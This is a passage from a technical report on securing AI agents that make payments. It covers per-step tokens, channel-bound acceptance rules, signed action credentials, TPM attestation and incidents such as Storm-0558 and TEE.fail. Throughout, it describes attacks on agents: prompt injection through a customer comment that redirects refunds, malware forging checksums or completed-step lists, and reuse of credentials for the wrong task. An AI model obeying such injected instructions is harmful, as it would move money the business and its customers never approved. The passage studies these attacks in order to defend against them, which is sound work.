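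Agents are already spending real money. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Visa announced live transactions by agents in July, and that shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200. These purchases don't show how well signed mandates work, because an agent can also pay with an ordinary stored card.

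## Agentic JWT and session-bound identity: tying a token to one step of a workflow

A mandate limits a payment but doesn't show whether the required earlier steps took place. Suppose the online shop splits the work of issuing refunds among three agents. A supervisor reads the requests and passes them to a checker, which compares each one with its order. The manager then approves the batch, and a payer sends the money. All three agents run in one program on the Frankfurt server. With ordinary OAuth they might share a token, so the checker could pay refunds itself, or the payer could start before the manager has approved anything.

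Two proposals address this. Agentic JWT has the authorization server issue a separate token for each step. Session-bound agent identity gives the payment service a rule for deciding whether the credentials it receives belong together.

### Agentic JWT

A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a common format for signed tokens. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) added fields that identify the agent and the step it is carrying out. The current version, *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), is an individual IETF draft from June 2026.

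The shop first registers its agents with the authorization server. A small library inside the program, called a shim, computes a checksum for each agent:

checksum = SHA-256(agent's name, prompt template, tools, settings)

The tools part covers each tool's name, description and parameters. The settings can include the name of the language model and how random its output may be. By default the checksum leaves out the code behind each tool, so a developer can change what the refund tool does without changing the checksum. An optional deeper checksum includes the code, with comments and formatting removed.

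The shop also registers the workflow: which steps are required, which agent may perform each one, and which steps need approval first. When the payer wants to start at 14:05, four things happen:

1. The shim computes the payer's checksum again. It sends this to the authorization server with the name of the step, the chain of agents that handed the work on, and a list of completed steps.
2. The authorization server compares the checksum with the latest one registered for the payer.
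3. It checks that the payer may perform this step and that the list includes every required earlier step, including the manager's approval.
4. It issues a token that lasts five minutes.

The main contents of the token might be these, with illustrative hashes:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "aud": "https://pay.example.com",
  "sub": "payer",
  "exp": 1796130600,
  "scope": "refund:write",
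  "cnf": { "jwk": "the payer's public key" },
  "intent": {
    "workflow_id": "refunds-2026-12-01-A",
    "workflow_step": "pay_refunds",
    "executed_by": "payer",
    "delegation_chain": "f3e8d9c7b2a41a3c",
    "step_sequence_hash": "a7c9e2f4b8d61c3f"
  },
  "agent_proof": {
    "agent_checksum": "sha256:a3c7f2...",
    "registration_id": "reg_payer_1796040000"
  }
}
```

"delegation_chain" is the first 16 digits of SHA-256("supervisor|checker|payer"), and "step_sequence_hash" is the same kind of hash over the names of the steps. The chain records who passed the work to whom. The registered workflow determines who may act next, so if the checker requests a token for "pay_refunds", the authorization server refuses because that step belongs to the payer.

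The token doesn't identify a particular refund, so for five minutes the payer can use it for any refund the payment service allows under "refund:write". Goswami's 2025 example had a field for task details, such as the code repository an agent was working on, but the 2026 draft does not list that field.

### How Goswami tested it

Goswami built a system of four agents that finds and repairs vulnerable software packages. A supervisor directs the others, a planner looks up vulnerabilities, a classifier identifies the type of package, and a patcher changes the code on GitHub. Only the patcher needs write access. A proxy checked the tokens because GitHub does not support them.

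Goswami ran attacks from a list of twelve threats, first against ordinary OAuth tokens and then against Agentic JWT. The threats included replaying a stolen token, skipping an approval and having a weak agent manipulate a stronger one. Goswami reports that the new tokens blocked 100% of the threat requests, but gives neither the number of requests nor the results for each threat, and leaves the full results to a later paper. Goswami also doesn't report how many legitimate requests the system wrongly refused.

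The cost appears to be small. The 2026 draft puts the extra time for issuing a token at about 4.3% over standard OAuth.

### When the prompt changes

Changing even one word of the payer's prompt template changes its checksum. The authorization server then refuses to issue tokens, with the error "code integrity violation", until the shop registers the new version. This is useful if an intruder made the change, but developers also edit prompts often.

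Goswami suggests registering new versions automatically when the shop releases its software. Anyone who can change the release process could then register a malicious prompt as the approved one. This risk is realistic, because the TanStack attackers of May 2026 ran their code during a genuine release. A person should at least review changes to the prompts of agents that can move money.

During a gradual release, servers still running the old prompt lose access as soon as the shop registers the new one, because the authorization server must compare each checksum with the latest registration.

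The draft's written instructions and sample code use different field names and arrange the data differently before hashing it. A programmer who followed the instructions would therefore get a different checksum for the same agent than one who followed the code.

### What a matching checksum proves

Even an accurate checksum is little help in predicting what an agent will do. It covers the prompt template but not the text that later fills it, such as a customer's comment. If the comment contains a hidden instruction to pay a second account, the checksum stays the same. Goswami concedes that ordinary substitutions are hard to distinguish from prompt injection, and that the system's method for telling them apart still needs testing in a range of real situations. The checksum also identifies the model only by name, so it would not change if the provider altered the model and kept the name. The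 first version of the IETF draft, Goswami's *Secure Intent Protocol* (2025), excludes "Model non-determinism or LLM safety" from its scope.

The checksum also may not match the prompt the agent is running. The authorization server compares the value it receives with the value it stored, but it can't independently check the agent. Every token contains the checksum, so any service that receives a token can read it. Malware in the shop's program could run a different prompt and send the registered checksum. It would also need the separate credential that protects token requests, but in Goswami's own implementation that is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The 2025 paper offers attestation from a TEE as an option, which would give the authorization server better evidence.

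The list of completed steps has the same weakness. The payer's program supplies the list, and the prescribed check tests only whether the approval step's name is on it, so malware could add the name. The hash in the token doesn't prevent this, because it covers only step names, which the malware already knows. Goswami recommends that the authorization server keep its own record of delegation chains. The server should also keep its own record of approvals, and mark this step as complete only after verifying the manager's signature.

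The draft recommends that services check for proof of possession but does not require it. If the payment service skips this check, a thief who copies the token has five minutes to use it. Workflow checks are also off by default, and a service that doesn't support the new fields will treat the token as an ordinary JWT.

### Stronger chains

Other designs make the chain of agents harder to forge. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each delegation token contains a hash of the token before it, so replacing an earlier token invalidates the later ones. In *HDP* (2026), several parties sign the chain as it grows, but the chain is only a record and does not limit what an agent may do.

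*Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that a record is not enough, because each agent should get less authority than the one that handed it the work, and a list of names doesn't enforce this. *AGENTCAP* (2026) enforces it with a rule similar to Ganesan's for child mandates, and also limits the number of calls and further delegations. If the payer may make 40 refunds, it could let a helper make 10, but not 50.

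### Context diversion

Suppose the shop has two batches of refunds. The manager has approved batch A but hasn't yet seen batch B. The payer connects to the payment service with a signed permission for batch A, proves that it holds the right key, and sends an attestation that its server is healthy. It then requests a refund from batch B. The payment service verifies the permission, the key and the attestation, but it doesn't compare the batch in the permission with the batch in the request, so it pays the refund.

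*A Core Acceptance Profile for Session-Bound Agent Identity* (Okutomi, 2026) calls this failure context diversion. The credentials are all valid, but the service accepts them for a different task, customer, agent or service from the one intended. This can happen by accident, such as when a program reuses a connection for its next task, or because an attacker combines a permission from one place with a proof from another.

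Okutomi's proposal is an individual IETF draft that changed quickly in July 2026. The 30 July version, *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, replaced "session" with "channel" because a session can span several connections, while acceptance applies to only one.

The draft distinguishes three keys. A policy authority, such as the shop's authorization server, uses its key to sign the permission, which the draft calls an authority grant. The agent uses its own key to sign a session proof that ties the grant to the current connection. The TLS key identifies the computer at the other end of the connection, which may run several agents. The payment service may accept one of these keys in place of another only if its policy allows it, and it must never accept the policy authority's key in place of the agent's, or the reverse.

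### The acceptance rule

The payment service may accept the agent only if the grant, the proof, the connection, any required attestation and the service's own policy all describe the same interaction. Okutomi divides this into eight comparisons:

| Label | What the service compares | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | The connection and the computer at the other end | The refund server's TLS key |
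| D1 | The state of the machine, if policy requires it | Approved software in the TPM's report |
| D2 | The link between the evidence and this connection | A proof signed for this connection |
| D3 | Service, customer and environment | The shop's live account, not its test account |
| D4 | The acting program | The payer, not the checker |
| D5 | Task or delegation | Batch A |
| D6 | Target and operation | A refund for order 1207 |
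| D7 | Authority | Refunds up to €500 |

For D3 to D7, the service needs expected values from a source it trusts. It must not take them from the agent's request, because a request for batch B would then always match itself. It also must not use a language model to guess whether two descriptions mean the same thing. For the refunds, the payment service would need a record showing that the manager approved only batch A.

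The checks run in this order:

1. The service verifies the grant's signature, issuer, recipient and expiry time.
2. It verifies the session proof with the agent's key and confirms that the grant authorizes that key.
3. It recomputes the values that tie the proof to the grant and the connection.
4. It checks the attestation, if policy requires one, and confirms that it belongs to this connection.
5. It compares the task, target and other details with its own expected values.
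6. It records the proof as used and only then accepts the agent.

Step 3 relies on a feature of TLS called an exporter. Both ends of a connection can use it to compute a value from the connection's secret keys:

connection value = TLS-Exporter(label, context)

The context includes the hash of the grant, the task, the target and a nonce from the payment service. The agent signs a hash of the resulting value. If a thief copies the grant and the proof to another connection, the value there is different, so the proof fails. The proof also fails if the agent reuses it for another batch on the same connection, because the task has changed.

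If the connection drops, the agent needs a new proof. Step 6 requires all the payment service's machines to share one reliable list of used proofs, at least for actions like refunds that must not happen twice. If that list is unavailable, the service should normally refuse the request, so an outage can stop legitimate agents, as it can with short-lived tokens.

The rule blocks a thief who has no key. Malware that can use the payer's key can open its own connection and sign a valid proof, but only for tasks that both the grant and the payment service allow. A misled agent faces the same limits. The comparison at D5 fails if the injected instruction concerns a refund in batch B, but every comparison may succeed if it concerns a false claim in batch A.

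Okutomi also describes a risk in chains of agents. A supervisor that creates a helper and its key may keep a copy of the key. It could then act as the helper, and no one could tell from a signature which of them made it. If this matters, the service has to require hardware evidence that the supervisor cannot use the helper's key.

The draft is not ready to use by itself. It leaves message formats and several other choices to later specifications, so two programs that follow only this draft cannot work together. Its direct method also requires the agent's own TLS connection to reach the service that checks it, but some gateways, such as Google's Agent Gateway, end that connection on the way. Okutomi gives requirements for gateways but no complete method, and reports no tests with real agents.

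### One credential for one refund

Agentic JWT identifies the workflow step but not the specific refund, while Okutomi's rule requires an exact action to compare. A credential that includes a hash of the action, along with the other bindings, can connect the two. The credential below illustrates this and is not part of either draft.

At 14:12 the payer wants to refund €250 for order 1207. The payment service sends a random challenge, and the runtime writes down the action:

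```
{
  "type": "refund",
  "order": "1207",
  "amount": "250.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "payee": "card-8841",
  "service": "https://pay.example.com",
  "workflow": "refunds-2026-12-01-A",
  "step": "pay_refunds",
  "agent_key": "q7RkV2...",
  "zone": "frankfurt",
  "nbf": 1796130000,
  "exp": 1796131800,
  "challenge": "Zk3v9T..."
}
```

The runtime then computes

action hash = SHA-256(the exact bytes of this record)

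and collects four signatures that all cover this hash:

```
{
  "action": "the record above",
  "person":  { "passkey": "manager-1",
               "signature": "MEUCIQ..." },
  "place":   { "issuer": "https://verify.example.com",
               "agent_key": "q7RkV2...",
               "zone": "frankfurt", "trust": "medium",
               "signature": "MEYCIQ..." },
  "step":    { "issuer": "https://auth.example.com",
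               "completed": ["check_orders", "manager_approval"],
               "signature": "MEQCIB..." },
  "machine": { "signature": "MEUCIA..." }
}
```

- **Person:** The manager reads the details and signs the action hash with a passkey.
- **Place:** The server's TPM uses the action hash as the nonce in its location evidence. The verifier checks this evidence, confirms that the same TPM holds the agent's key, and signs the result. It needs only the hash, so it learns nothing about the customer or the amount.
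- **Step:** The authorization server looks in its own records to see whether the checker has finished, and verifies the manager's signature itself. It then signs a statement that the payment may go ahead.
- **Machine:** The agent's key signs the action hash together with a value from the TLS connection. The other signatures don't cover the connection, so if it drops while the manager is reading, the agent can reconnect without asking for a second approval.

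Time needs no signature of its own, because the record contains the start and end of the permitted period. The credential leaves out the action hash, so that the payment service has to compute it from the record. The service then makes nine checks:

1. The record has every required field and no unknown ones. The service computes the action hash.
2. The service's address is its own, and it issued this challenge and hasn't yet accepted it.
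3. By the service's own clock, it is between 14:00 and 14:30.
4. The shop has registered the agent's key, and the machine's signature covers the action hash and this connection.
5. The verifier's signature covers the same hash, names the same key and confirms the required zone and trust level.
6. The manager's passkey signature covers the same hash.
7. The authorization server's signature covers the same hash and confirms the earlier steps.
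8. The service's own records show that the order belongs to the shop, that nobody has refunded it, that this card paid for it, and that the amount is within the price and the shop's limit.
9. The service marks the challenge as used and the order as refunded in one operation, then pays the amount in the record.

Suppose someone changes the amount from €250 to €450. The order cost €480, so check 8 would not catch the change. But the changed record has a different hash. If an outsider made the change in transit, check 4 fails because the machine signed the old hash.

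Malware on the server can pass checks 4 and 5. It can have the TPM sign the new hash, and it can request a new location result, which will be valid because the server really is in Frankfurt. Check 6 still fails because the manager's signature covers the hash for €250. The malware would have to send the manager a new request for €450, and the manager would have to approve it.

| What happens | First check that fails |
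|---|---|
| Someone sends the credential again after the payment | 2 |
| The agent sends it at 14:31 | 3 |
| A thief sends it from another computer | 4 |
| The shop moves the server to Oslo, and its sensor reports this correctly | 5 |
| Malware raises the amount and signs again | 6 |
| The checker never looked at the order | 7, because the authorization server would not have signed |
| A misled agent names the wrong card, and the manager approves | 8 |
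| A customer lies about a damaged product, and the manager approves | None |

Stealing the authorization server's key would also be less useful than usual, because the thief could pass check 7 but would still need the manager's signature.

The drawback is that the manager has to sign every refund. For small ones, check 6 could instead test whether the refund is within a mandate, as in the Agent Authenticator, but malware could then change the amount to anything the mandate allows.

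### Authenticated Workflows: checks at every tool call

Few services are likely to make nine checks for each request. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, built a system that puts similar checks into the software connecting agents to their tools. The calling program signs each call together with the policy that governs it:

signature = Sign(key, arguments ‖ policy)

Before the tool runs, separate checking code verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has substituted another policy, and tests whether the policy allows the call. Policies from the company, the department and the tool's owner all apply, so adding a policy can only reduce what an agent may do. If the company forbids refunds to new accounts, no department can allow them.

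The system also gives better evidence of completed steps than Agentic JWT's list of names. When a tool finishes, it signs its result, and a later tool can require that signed result before it runs. For example, the refund tool could require the order check's signed result, which malware in the payer could not forge without the checking tool's key.

Rajagopalan and Rao connected the system to nine common agent frameworks and protocols, using 200 to 500 lines of code for each. They ran 174 test cases based on 11 types of attack, including prompt injection, stolen tokens and malicious tools. The system blocked every attack without blocking any legitimate calls. Creating a signature took about 0.1 milliseconds, and verifying one took slightly less. All the checks on a local tool call took under a millisecond. Optional checks by a language model added 150 to 500 milliseconds.

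These results show that the system reliably enforces a suitable policy, but someone still has to write that policy. In the tests based on real attacks, the policies blocked access to files containing credentials. The GitHub case Ganesan describes involved private repositories that the agent was allowed to read, so a ban on credential files would not have prevented that leak.

Whether a policy should allow a call may also depend on earlier calls. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of an agent that may read documents and send email, but must not email confidential documents to outsiders. Each call is acceptable alone, but the combination may not be. With *AGENTCAP*, a token can list combinations of actions that the agent must not perform.

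Rajagopalan and Rao assume that an attacker may control the application but can't alter the frameworks or the checking code, and they exclude attacks on the program's memory. The checking code often runs in the same process as the agent, so malware on the Frankfurt server might be able to switch off the local checks, though it could not switch off those the payment service runs on its own machines.

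### After the service accepts the call

All these checks end when the service accepts the call. Okutomi requires each acceptance to include a note that acceptance does not prove the action was correct or succeeded. When the payment service refunds order 1207, its software might also cancel a subscription linked to the order, and the manager's signature covers the cancellation only if the action record includes it. A study from September 2026 found that binding a call's recorded fields stopped another agent from reusing the call, but did not prevent the approved call from having unapproved side effects.

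## What certificate authorities and attestation services must do

The payment service can rely on a signature from the Frankfurt server only if someone it trusts has linked the signing key to that server. A certificate authority makes this link, ideally after an attestation service has checked the server. Both must keep the link correct as people patch, repair and retire servers.

SPIRE, the SPIFFE Runtime Environment, is open-source software that issues SPIFFE certificates, the kind that Google's Agent Identity uses. It consists of a central server and a helper program on each machine. The helper obtains certificates for the other programs on its machine. SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it is not an AI agent. Suppose the online shop runs its own SPIRE server and has just bought a new machine for the refund agent.

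### Two keys in one chip

A TPM ships with an endorsement key. SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key*, the documentation of a commercial SPIFFE service, explains that the key's private part never leaves the chip. The manufacturer usually signs a certificate for the key that lists the chip's maker, model and firmware version.

The endorsement key normally only decrypts. To sign reports about the machine, the TPM creates a second key, called the attestation key, which the manufacturer's certificate doesn't mention. The SPIRE server therefore needs proof that both keys are in the same chip. *SPIRE TPM Plugin* (2022), an open-source add-on, gets this proof as follows:

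1. The helper has the TPM create an attestation key. It sends the public details of this key to the SPIRE server, along with the endorsement key's certificate.
2. The server accepts the endorsement key if a chip maker on its list signed the certificate, or if the key's hash is on the shop's own list.
3. The server encrypts a random secret so that only a chip with both keys can recover it.
4. The helper has the TPM decrypt the secret and sends it back.
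5. If the secret is correct, the server gives the machine a SPIFFE name that contains the hash of its TPM key.

Step 3 works because the challenge names the attestation key:

key name = SHA-256(attestation key's public part ‖ its properties)

challenge = Encrypt(endorsement key, secret, key name)

The TPM releases the secret only if a key with that name is loaded in it. Suppose a forger makes an attestation key in software and sends it with a copy of the shop's endorsement certificate. The forger's computer can't decrypt the challenge, and the shop's TPM won't release the secret for a key it doesn't have.

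The name also covers the key's properties, so the server can require a key that cannot leave the chip and that signs only reports the TPM has produced. If the key could sign other data, malware could write a false report and have the TPM sign it.

The new machine's name might be this, split over two lines:

```
spiffe://shop.example/agent/tpm/
  1b5bbe2e96054f7bc34ebe7ba9a4a9eac5611c6879285ceff6094fa556af485c
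```

### Which computer the chip is in

If the shop trusts a chip maker in step 2, it admits every TPM that company has certified, including the one in a thief's laptop. What the laptop could then obtain depends on which programs the shop allows on which machines. Using a list of hashes instead limits access to the shop's own chips, but someone has to add each one.

Even an exact hash identifies only the chip. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the documentation for an open-source attestation service, explains that the designers of the TPM standard deliberately kept information about the computer out of the endorsement certificate. The standard requires someone to confirm which computer the chip is in before relying on its reports, but provides no method. By default, Keylime doesn't check this, and the program enrolling the machine can choose its own identifier. An attacker might enrol a healthy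 spare machine under the refund server's name. The verifier would then keep checking the spare while the real server ran altered software.

A device identity certificate can close this gap. A computer's manufacturer can install one in the factory, and Keylime's *IDevID and IAK* describes it as usable for the life of the product. The shop can also issue its own, with a name such as refund-1.shop.example, and revoke it without involving the manufacturer. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, SPIRE's built-in TPM method requires a device certificate.

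SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity* describes three proofs that the new machine must give within five minutes. The TPM uses the attestation key to certify that the device key is in the same chip, signs a nonce with the device key, and solves the encrypted challenge described above. If someone copies the device certificate to another machine, the first proof fails.

Each machine needs the certificate installed before it can enrol, and SPIRL leaves this to the customer's own tools. If those tools mistakenly issue a certificate with the refund server's name for a key stored in another of the shop's machines, that machine will pass all three proofs.

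### Checking the software

These proofs identify the machine but do not examine its software. Krishnan and colleagues point out that a machine with a replaced helper program may still pass basic attestation.

Red Hat's *SPIFFE/SPIRE and Keylime* (2025) describes an experimental plugin that adds a software check. Before the SPIRE server issues a certificate, it checks with Keylime that the machine is registered and currently passes its policy. It then sends a nonce for the machine's TPM to sign and has Keylime verify the result. This exchange prevents a machine from using another machine's passing result.

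Keylime needs the TPM's register values and a log of what the machine started. The verifier recomputes each register's value from the log and compares it with the value the TPM signed. If they match, nobody has removed or changed a log entry. The verifier then looks up each entry in its list of expected values.

The log also keeps this list short. If the shop approves three firmware versions, two boot loaders and four kernels, a correct start-up could leave any of 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 values in the register, but the list needs only 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 hashes. The log also shows which component was wrong.

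After start-up, the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as programs use them. Its log records each file's hash at the moment of use, so the file may have changed since. IMA's settings determine which files it hashes. In the test described in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), it hashed every file that the machine executed and every file that the administrator account read. Those settings could miss a poisoned script loaded by a Python agent running under an ordinary account, because the machine executes the Python interpreter, which only reads the script.

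### The refund agent's certificate

Once the machine has its own certificate, the refund agent can request one from the helper. The helper identifies the requesting process, for example by its user account or container. If the shop's records allow this program on this machine, the agent receives a short-lived certificate with its SPIFFE name.

Red Hat explains that the helper uses the machine's saved identity for these requests instead of repeating the TPM exchange. This makes renewals fast. But if someone alters the server at 14:10, the helper may keep renewing the agent's certificate until the shop bans the machine or the helper has to attest again. The shop would need to connect Keylime's alarm to SPIRE so that a failed check gets the machine banned.

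Keylime itself can react quickly. In the 2019 test, the researchers ran a script that was not on the list of expected values. Keylime can detect such a violation in under a second, and the whole process of cutting the server off from the others took about three seconds. The cutoff worked because the other servers dropped their encrypted connections to that server when they received Keylime's notice.

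The payment service belongs to another company and would not normally receive that notice. Without a revocation signal such as CAEP, it would keep accepting the agent's certificate until the certificate expired. Suppose certificates last an hour and the helper renews each one halfway through. A banned agent's certificate would then have between 30 and 60 minutes left, or 45 on average, which is long enough to pay every refund in the batch.

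### Expected values after a patch

Every patch changes some file hashes. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that a verifier cannot tell from a hash whether a file changed because of an attack or a legitimate update. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes an experiment with Keylime in which unexpected operating-system updates made attestation fail. The experiment also found five weaknesses that let an attacker's changes escape IMA's checks, so an operator can get too many false alarms and still miss an attack.

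For a planned patch, the shop can avoid most false alarms by doing things in the right order:

1. It obtains the new hashes, from the software's publisher or from a test machine, and adds them to the list.
2. It patches and restarts the servers in groups.
3. It removes the old hashes after the last server has restarted.

Healthy servers fail if the shop skips the first step. If it forgets the third, an attacker can reinstall the old version and bring back the hole that the patch fixed. Keylime's documentation describes attackers doing this with old boot loaders, which computers still accepted because the publisher's signature was valid.

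Publishers can also sign each file's hash, so that the verifier checks a signature instead of keeping an entry for every new version. This saves work, but on its own it brings back the problem of old versions with valid signatures. Installation scripts also cause difficulty because they change settings on the machine and produce files that nobody has signed. The 2021 paper proposes an intermediate store that rewrites packages so that a verifier can check their changes.

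A patch can also disable a condition-bounded key, like those WinMagic proposes, unless someone has authorized the new register values.

False alarms matter more as the number of checks grows. A company that checks 200 servers once a minute makes 288,000 checks a day. If one check in a million failed by mistake, a healthy server would fail a check about every three and a half days. Forgetting to update the expected hash after a patch is worse because every patched server fails at once. Keylime warns that an attacker could also cause failures deliberately, and that these could spread to any systems that act on its results.

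### When the verifier is down

If Keylime is down, machines that have already enrolled can keep renewing certificates, but nothing checks their software, and new machines can't complete the check. If the SPIRE server is down, no machine can renew its certificates.

With one-hour certificates renewed halfway through, a SPIRE outage does no harm for the first 30 minutes. After that, certificates start to expire. If renewals are spread evenly over time, then after T minutes the share of agents that have stopped is

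(T − 30) / 30, for T between 30 and 60

so half have stopped after 45 minutes and all of them after an hour. Renewing earlier gives more protection. If the helper renewed every 15 minutes, the first agent would stop only after 45 minutes, but the server would have twice as many requests to handle.

The shop has to decide in advance whether the SPIRE server should refuse machines it can't check during a Keylime outage. An attacker who can disable Keylime can enrol an altered machine if the server accepts unchecked machines, or keep restarted servers out of service if it refuses them. A sensible compromise for refunds would be to refuse new machines, let recently checked ones continue for an hour or two, and lower the amount they may refund without the manager's approval. A hospital might accept a longer gap in checking, because stopping its systems could harm patients.

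A second verifier at another site reduces outages, but it needs the same expected values as the first. If the shop updates only one verifier after a patch, a server may pass or fail depending on which one it reaches.

### Replacing keys and machines

Nobody can copy a TPM key, which is its main advantage, but this also means that nobody can back it up. If the refund server's motherboard fails, a replacement usually comes with a new TPM and therefore a new endorsement key. The shop then has to remove the old hash, add the new one and issue another device certificate. The payment service has to register the agent's new key. If the manager's mandate names the agent's old key, as in the Agent Authenticator, the manager has to sign a new mandate.

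The shop must also remove a server's old hash from the list when it sells the server. Otherwise, the buyer's machine can still pass the TPM challenge, and might receive the refund agent's certificate if the buyer also runs a matching program. Erasing the disk does not prevent this, because the endorsement key is in the chip.

### What services can learn about a device

According to SPIRL, the hash of the endorsement key uniquely identifies the chip. Two services that receive the hash can compare records and find that they dealt with the same machine, even if its owner used different accounts. The shop wants a server to be recognizable in this way, but this is less welcome on the manager's laptop, which the manager may also use for banking, medical appointments and job applications.

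An issuer such as SPIRE can hide the endorsement key from other services, which receive only the certificate it issues. If the issuer gave the laptop a different key and name for each service, the services could not use the certificates to link the laptop's identities, but the issuer still could. Chrome's device-bound sessions avoid the problem by sending no attestation, so websites can't verify where the key is stored. TPMs also support direct anonymous attestation, in which a chip proves that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. That would suit the laptop but not the refund server, because the payment service must identify the particular machine it is dealing with.

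*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes nearly the opposite, a worldwide registry of agents with an index of hardware fingerprints. Each device could support at most one identity in a shared namespace, so that one person would need a thousand devices to pose as a thousand agents. This would certainly raise the cost, though the accepted devices include security keys that sell for tens of dollars.

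In Drake's design, an operator can revoke the link between an identity and a device, but nobody can revoke the identity itself, and its reputation is permanent. A month of misuse by a thief could therefore stay on the refund agent's record for good. The shop's three agents also share one server, so only one of them could have its own hardware-backed identity there. Drake keeps reputation and monitoring in separate services so that the registry does not become a surveillance system, but a permanent identifier that every service can read still makes tracking easy.

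### Storm-0558: a stolen signing key

All these checks lead to a certificate or token that an issuer signs, so anyone who steals the issuer's signing key can skip them. SPIRE, for example, can load the private key of the certificate authority it relies on from a disk. If the shop uses that option and a thief copies the key, the thief can certify a "refund agent" on any computer, even one without a TPM.

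In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one of the company's private signing keys to forge login tokens and read email at more than twenty organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use it to open business and government mailboxes too. The State Department noticed the intrusion in its mail logs. A US government review found in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. It also found that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after the manual process contributed to an outage.

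Binding the tokens to a client's key would not have helped by itself, because a forger who writes the token can put the hash of their own key in its "cnf" field and then give a valid proof of possession. LevelBlue, a security company, warns that some login providers still fail to retire old keys or to check a token's issuer and intended recipient.

Microsoft invalidated the key and fixed the faulty check. In 2024 it reported that it had moved its token-signing keys to hardware that also replaces them automatically. NIST, the US standards agency, responded to attacks of this kind in November 2023 by adding rules for token issuers to its catalogue of security controls. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft, set out how to follow them:

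- **Storage:** Systems with a moderate or high security rating must keep signing keys in hardware. High-rated systems must use a hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated device that stores keys and signs with them.
- **Replacement:** A cloud provider should use a signing key for at most 30 days if several customers share it, or three months if each customer has its own. For a system on an organization's own premises, the limit is a year.
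- **Retirement:** The issuer should remove an old key from its published list so that services stop accepting it. It must then destroy every copy, including backups.

The draft is written for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, and is voluntary unless a policy or contract requires it. Under the 30-day limit, the seven-year-old key that Storm-0558 used would have been useless long before 2023, if services had stopped accepting it.

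An HSM prevents copying of the signing key, but an intruder who controls the issuing server might still use the HSM to sign false tokens until someone removes the intruder. These tokens are hard to spot. In *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo told Fierce Network that a stolen signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with. A payment service could catch some forgeries by asking the authorization server whether it has a record of issuing the token, but this adds a request and makes payments depend on that server being up.

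### TEE.fail: attestation keys taken from the processor

*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, describes an attack on the trusted execution environments in current Intel and AMD servers. The attack needs physical access to the server and equipment that costs under $1,000.

The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reports that researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. Someone with such a key can sign a false report that protected software is running on the machine. The researchers also used extracted keys to defeat Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors, so an unprotected AI workload could appear protected. According to SecurityWeek, two similar attacks published shortly before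 worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither planned to issue mitigations. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's system, says the system's security model excludes attackers with specialized equipment and physical access to the running machine, and argues that attacks like TEE.fail confirm that this exclusion was right. The exclusion is reasonable if the shop owns the server and locks the room, but much less reassuring if the shop chose a TEE because it didn't want to trust the hosting company, which has physical access to the machine.

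The affected servers still have no complete fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the problem to how the processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can change. AMD responded to an earlier attack, BadRAM, by adding a memory check at start-up and reporting its result in attestation, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that a later low-cost device got around checks of this kind.

The same paper shows that an attacker may not need physical access. It describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor, an older-generation server chip, derives its attestation keys. With that secret, an attacker may be able to sign reports showing up-to-date firmware, so installing a patch afterwards might not make the chip trustworthy again.

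Until new hardware arrives, a verifier can also require evidence of who has the machine. *TEE Anchor* proposes an additional endorsement from an organization, and notes that tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. Krishnan and colleagues describe a related Intel system, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which shows who physically possesses a server. With either one, an attacker couldn't buy a server, extract its key and pose as a machine in the shop's data centre. A dishonest employee there could still extract a key from one of the data centre's own servers, so the shop has to trust the staff as well as the processor.

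TEE.fail also casts some doubt on Ganesan's assurance levels, which rank a TEE above a TPM. The attack doesn't reach the keys in a separate TPM chip, because the chip keeps them out of the server's main memory. For a server in an untrusted building, a TEE's report may therefore deserve less confidence than Ganesan's ranking gives it. However, a TPM that runs as firmware inside the main processor could share some of the processor's weaknesses.

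### Which bindings survive

The table shows what happens to each binding if a thief steals the key the shop's authorization server uses to sign tokens, or extracts the attestation key from the refund server's TEE.

| Binding | Stolen token-signing key | Attestation key extracted from a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Fails if the payment service takes the manager's name from the token; survives if it checks the manager's passkey signature itself | Survives, if the payment service draws the approval screen |
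| Device | Fails if the service takes the agent's key from the token; survives if it compares the key with its own records | Fails for that server; if the service accepts any genuine processor, fake machines can pass too |
| Place | Fails if the location is only a field in the token; survives if a separate verifier signs it | Fails if the TEE signs the location; a separate TPM's signature survives, but someone at the machine can mislead the sensor |
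| Time | Fails if the service relies on the token's expiry time; survives if the manager signed the time limits | Survives, because the payment service uses its own clock |
| Task | Fails if the token alone describes the task; survives if the manager signed the details or the service has its own record | Survives for actions the manager signed individually; within a broad mandate, the attacker can choose the refunds |

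A binding still holds after an issuer's key is stolen if the payment service checks it against a signature or record that the stolen key can't produce. A credential with four separate signatures therefore resists such a theft better than a token with four extra fields. This protection weakens if the authorization server also registers the managers' passkeys, because an intruder there could register a new passkey and approve refunds in a manager's name.

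### What NIST asks of organizations

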